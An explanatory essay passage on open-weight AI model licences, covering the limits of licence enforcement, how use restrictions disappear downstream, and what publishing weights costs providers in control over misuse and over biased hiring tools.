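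The company that trained the model now has no account to suspend, no logs to search and no classifier that checks the firm's requests. It can publish an improved version, but it can't replace the copy on the firm's server. This independence is part of the appeal for the firm. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* lists the rate limits, sudden price changes and model retirements that such a firm avoids. When Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop working.

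After the weights are downloaded, the licence still applies and the model keeps its trained refusals. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can weaken the refusals. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that a developer can also weaken them by accident while adapting a model for ordinary work. When they wrote, nobody had a reliable way to prevent harmful modification, though researchers were trying to make it harder and more expensive.

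### What the licences restrict

Some open-weight licences resemble the contracts for hosted models. Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees not to use it for a list of prohibited purposes. The Llama 4 policy also requires a company to tell its end users about any known dangers of its AI system, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts. In the ranking firm's case, this requirement would protect the recruiter but not the applicant.

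Responsible AI licences (RAIL) give other developers a ready-made set of similar restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examines 77 clauses from seven licences, including several RAIL licences and the one for Llama 2, and sorts them into 22 types. Almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some restrictions apply only in particular settings. For example, one RAIL licence for image models, quoted by Henderson and Lemley, forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

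These licences may still omit the rule that matters most to job applicants whose applications are rejected unread. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both required a qualified professional to review certain sensitive outputs, but the closest Llama clause that Henderson and Lemley found prohibited only the unlicensed practice of a profession. Recruiting a warehouse manager doesn't require a professional licence, so an employer could reject 350 applications unread without breaking that clause.

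Permissive licences drop the list of forbidden uses. Apache 2.0 and MIT, both written for ordinary software, let anyone use, change and sell the licensed material as long as they keep the required notices. According to AI Central, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use the Apache licence, and Zhipu's GLM-5 uses MIT. DeepSeek's early models had restrictions on use, but the company later moved to MIT. OpenAI forbids its API customers to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review, but the Apache licence on gpt-oss contains no such rule.

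Restrictions on use are still common among smaller releases. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licences, which restrict how a model may be used, on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and open-source licences on 61.5%. In September 2022, only 0.54% of the site's model repositories used OpenRAIL, the best-known type of RAIL licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023).

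Some of the newest restrictions protect the developer's revenue. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Meta set the same threshold for companies that sell access to its Muse Spark Open model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0.

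Moonshot's licence exempts products that only embed the model in particular features. OpenAI's approval rule for routers contains almost the same exemption, although OpenAI wants to control access and Moonshot presumably wants a share of hosting revenue. The ranking firm needs no agreement under either rule.

### Whether the licence binds anyone

A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid. If the user breaks a condition of the licence, the permission can end and the owner can sue for infringement. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this works for weights, because copyright may not protect them.

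In the United States, copyright requires a human author. Programmers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley argue that training a model is similar. They also argue that weights are functional, more like a procedure than a text, and copyright does not protect procedures.

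Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights differ from compiled software, which courts protect even though it is also a long string of numbers that people can't read, because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights. A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but automated tools make much of that selection. It could also argue that the model contains copies of works the developer owns. AI companies have good reason to avoid that argument, since authors and artists who sue them make the same claim about their own work.

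When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no court had decided whether copyright protects model weights, and the doubt has persisted. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation compares a file of weights to data and says it contains no copyrightable works. The foundation released its own licence for AI models in May 2026, so Dolan has an interest in showing that older licences suit models poorly.

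A contract can restrict someone even without copyright, but only if that person agreed to it. Meta makes people accept its terms before they can download Llama from the official source. Other people then upload copies elsewhere, sometimes with the terms changed or missing. If the ranking firm downloads one of those copies and never sees Meta's terms, Meta will struggle to show that the firm agreed to them.

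Even a clear agreement may not be enough, because US courts disagree about whether a contract can restrict the copying of something that copyright leaves free. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that federal copyright law does not override an ordinary two-party contract. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a similar claim by Genius, a lyrics website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition, such as a ban on training rival models, to fare worst. A narrow rule against harmful use, such as a ban on discriminatory hiring, has better prospects.

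These doubts matter less to a company that hosts its own model, because it can close an account first and argue about the contract later. The licensor of a downloaded model can stop a user who refuses to comply only by going to court.

Some people would not want these licences to be enforceable. The Free Software Foundation, quoted in Tux Machines' *Llama 3.1 Community License is not a free software license* (2025), objects that Meta's terms give the company powers that belong to elected legislatures. Henderson and Lemley accept that weak licences leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful uses, but they would still prefer statutes to define which uses are harmful.

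California has tried to combine licence terms with legal duties. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires certain developers to make licensees keep a tool that marks AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the tool must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The Act itself imposes the duty to stop, so that duty could bind a licensee even if the licence proved unenforceable. But the Act covers the labelling of content and would not help a rejected applicant.

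### How restrictions disappear

Even a valid licence can't influence someone who never sees it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often restrictions disappear between a model and the software built on it. From 1.6 million models, they selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, for Python programs that run those models, excluding programs that only mentioned them. They found 136,375 projects using 6,999 of these models.

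In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the links from models with licences written specifically for machine learning, many of which restrict use, led to a project with the same type of licence. For licences that forbid commercial use, the figure was 6.7%.

Jewitt and colleagues call this systemic non-compliance, but the rates may overstate breaches. A project's licence covers its own code, and a program that downloads a model from Hugging Face each time it runs does not redistribute the weights. The study is stronger evidence that people who read only the project's licence will not learn of the model's restrictions. Its software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts, so most were avoidable.

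Restrictions also disappear when people publish modified models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that modified versions tend to move from restrictive licences, such as those for Llama and Google's earlier Gemma models, to permissive ones or ones that require further modified versions to stay open. The researchers think pressure for openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. Google has since released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache licence.

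Companies that rent an open model from a cloud platform may never open its licence file. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, argues that cloud delivery preserves licence duties in theory but hides them in practice. Its opening example is Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor launched in March 2026. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, Cursor had built it on an earlier Kimi model without crediting Kimi's developer, Moonshot, and nobody had sued by the end of that month. The same page reports that the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the licence file from a model based on DeepSeek's. A small firm could easily overlook a ban on discrimination if well-known companies can overlook a duty as simple as giving credit.

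### Attempts to enforce a licence

Meta has made the best-documented attempts to control copies of an open-weight model. In March 2023 it sent GitHub a copyright complaint about its first Llama model. Meta alleged that most of the copies infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the complaint to a network of 403 repositories (Meta, 2023). Copies kept spreading, some people contested the complaints, and Meta eventually gave up, as Henderson and Lemley recount.

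A legal threat can still work against a target that is easy to find. In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project about modified Llama models. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the project removed the models from every repository it controlled. No court had to decide whether Meta was right, but the project could not remove copies others had already downloaded.

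Both cases concerned the distribution of models, but Meta has also responded to a forbidden use. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some with ties to the country's military, described a chatbot called ChatBIT that they had built on Llama 2 for military tasks without Meta's permission. GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* reports that Meta called this a violation and took unspecified action, but dismissed the role of one outdated model as irrelevant. Around the same time, Meta allowed the US government and its contractors to use Llama for national security, according to heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*.

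Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use rule by the end of 2024, despite an obvious opportunity. Licences for popular image models forbid harassment, yet people used the models to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered to make such images, but the suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, not on the model's licence.

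### Who still has a hold

Websites that host models can remove them, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that in 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face took down models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and that its staff cited a section of the underlying model's licence. The public record of one request was partly redacted, and another removal had no published request. A hosting site can therefore act on a licence without a court case, but outsiders may not learn who asked for the removal or why.

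Cloud companies have more control over models that are too large for most customers to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* predicts that most people will use it through Moonshot or a licensed host. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, note that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the $20 million threshold and so would need a contract with Moonshot. They argue that the US government could regulate these contracts if it wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models.

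A host can also apply its own rules. If the ranking firm ran a Qwen model on Bedrock, AWS could suspend the firm under its own policy, no matter how permissive Alibaba's licence is.

But ranking CVs does not require a model the size of Kimi K3. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) says less capable models are good enough for many business tasks. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta and Apple adapted the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer to run on a desktop computer. Cloud providers therefore have the most control over work that needs the most capable models, and much less over a small hiring tool.

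App stores and payment companies can refuse a business no matter which model it uses. The studio that sold conversations with invented people had to hide its payment system from Apple's and Google's reviewers, and it would have had to do the same with a downloaded model. App stores and payment companies matter most for products sold to consumers. The ranking firm can sell its software through its own website and invoice employers, and the company processing the payment would learn nothing about unread job applications.

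Regulators and courts keep their full powers over the deployer, because discrimination law, New York City's audit rule and the EU's AI Act apply to a hiring tool no matter who runs the model. The ranking firm might get less help complying with the AI Act, though. As TechCentral.ie explains, Article 53 exempts providers of truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless the models pose a systemic risk. A model under an Apache licence could qualify, but one whose licence has a revenue threshold probably would not.

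The ranking firm's customers may also ask about the model's licence. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, treats the licence as the first legal issue to check before using an open-weight model. A large employer's lawyers might therefore find a ban on discrimination that the ranking firm had overlooked. They would find no such ban in an Apache or MIT licence.

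### What openness costs for each kind of harm

A provider that publishes weights gives up very different amounts of influence over misuse and over context-specific harm.

| What the provider gives up | Effect on misuse | Effect on context-specific harm |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and monitoring | Large: nobody can connect suspicious requests across accounts | Small for hiring: the logs never showed who read the applications |
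| The power to close accounts | Large, though many banned users return or switch models | Small for hiring, larger for products whose breach outsiders can see |
| Control over trained refusals | Large for malware, small for emails that look ordinary | Small: the provider allows CV scoring anyway |
| A list of forbidden uses, if the licence is permissive | Small: criminals ignore it | Moderate: companies' lawyers may read it |
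| The power to replace a faulty version | Moderate: old copies lack new safeguards | Large: nobody can correct a bias for every deployer at once |

How much enforcement providers lose when weights are public depends on how many offenders move to their own copies and how many of those the provider would have stopped. Suppose, using invented figures, that hosted providers stop 60 of every 100 scam operations but only one of every 100 employers that reject applications without reading them. If 30% of each group moves to downloaded models, providers lose the chance to stop 18 scam operations (30% of 60) and 0.3 employers (30% of one). This is why the claim that openness destroys "all" of a provider's reach is nearly right for some harms but matters little for others, where providers stopped few offenders to begin with.

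In practice the gap is probably wider, because providers ban scammers, and those who would have been caught have the most to gain from switching to a model that nobody monitors. Careless employers don't have that reason to switch. The ranking firm usually chooses the model for them, and Legal 500 lists lower costs, control over data and the ability to modify the model among the usual reasons for choosing one with public weights. The firm might switch without ever thinking about the rule on human review.

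For misuse, the loss also depends on which models people can already download. The first open-weight model that can write convincing phishing emails in 20 languages gives scammers something new, but the tenth adds little, and withholding it would not stop them. Email services and banks can still catch some scams, whichever model wrote the message.

### What a local copy makes easier to test

Publishing the weights also makes some kinds of testing easier. To check for racial bias, the ranking firm could score 400 past applications again under different names, and repeat the test 50 times to separate bias from random variation. With its own copy of the model, the firm would pay only for computer time and would not have to send real applicants' CVs to another company.

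An auditor could also run the same test through an API. The larger advantage of local access is that the model stays the same. If an auditor tests the firm's copy in January, the results still apply to that copy in December, provided the firm has not retrained it or changed its instructions. A hosted model may have been updated or retired by then.

Outside researchers benefit too, because they can test an open-weight model without an account that its provider could close. But the published weights do not include the ranking firm's instructions or any employer's cut-off, so testing the model doesn't show researchers how the product treats applicants. They usually can't search the training data for the source of a bias either, because the companies behind most open-weight models keep it secret, as AI Central notes.

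A firm that finds a bias in its copy can retrain the model and repeat the test. But retraining can also make the model more biased. Training on the CVs of past hires, for example, may teach it the employers' prejudices. AI Central reports that adapting a model in this way can take only hours on one powerful graphics processor.

### Why openness still matters for hiring

Releasing a model's weights can weaken enforcement even when the harm depends on the setting in which the model is used. OpenAI could suspend FoloToy after consumer advocates tested its teddy bear, but it could not have cut off a toy that ran on a downloaded model. A provider that hosts its model could also search its traffic for therapy chatbots or companion apps whose instructions reveal their purpose and cut them off, but it can do neither when they run on downloaded weights.

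When a hiring model's weights are public, its provider can't repair the copies other firms are running. If the provider discovered that the model marked down people with gaps in their work history, it could publish a correction, but it might not know who was using the old version. The ranking firm's copy would go on marking down the same people until someone at the firm noticed the announcement, installed the new version and checked how it changed the scores.

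Documentation could reduce this problem. Stability AI, which develops image models, has told the US government that it publishes known risks and limitations so that deployers can decide what further protection they need. Developers usually put such information in a model card, a short document released with the model. A 2026 position paper is titled *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. A card useful to the ranking firm would include the results of bias tests on CVs, the prompts used in those tests and an address for reporting problems. Hugging Face could also notify the accounts that had downloaded a faulty version, although this would miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere.
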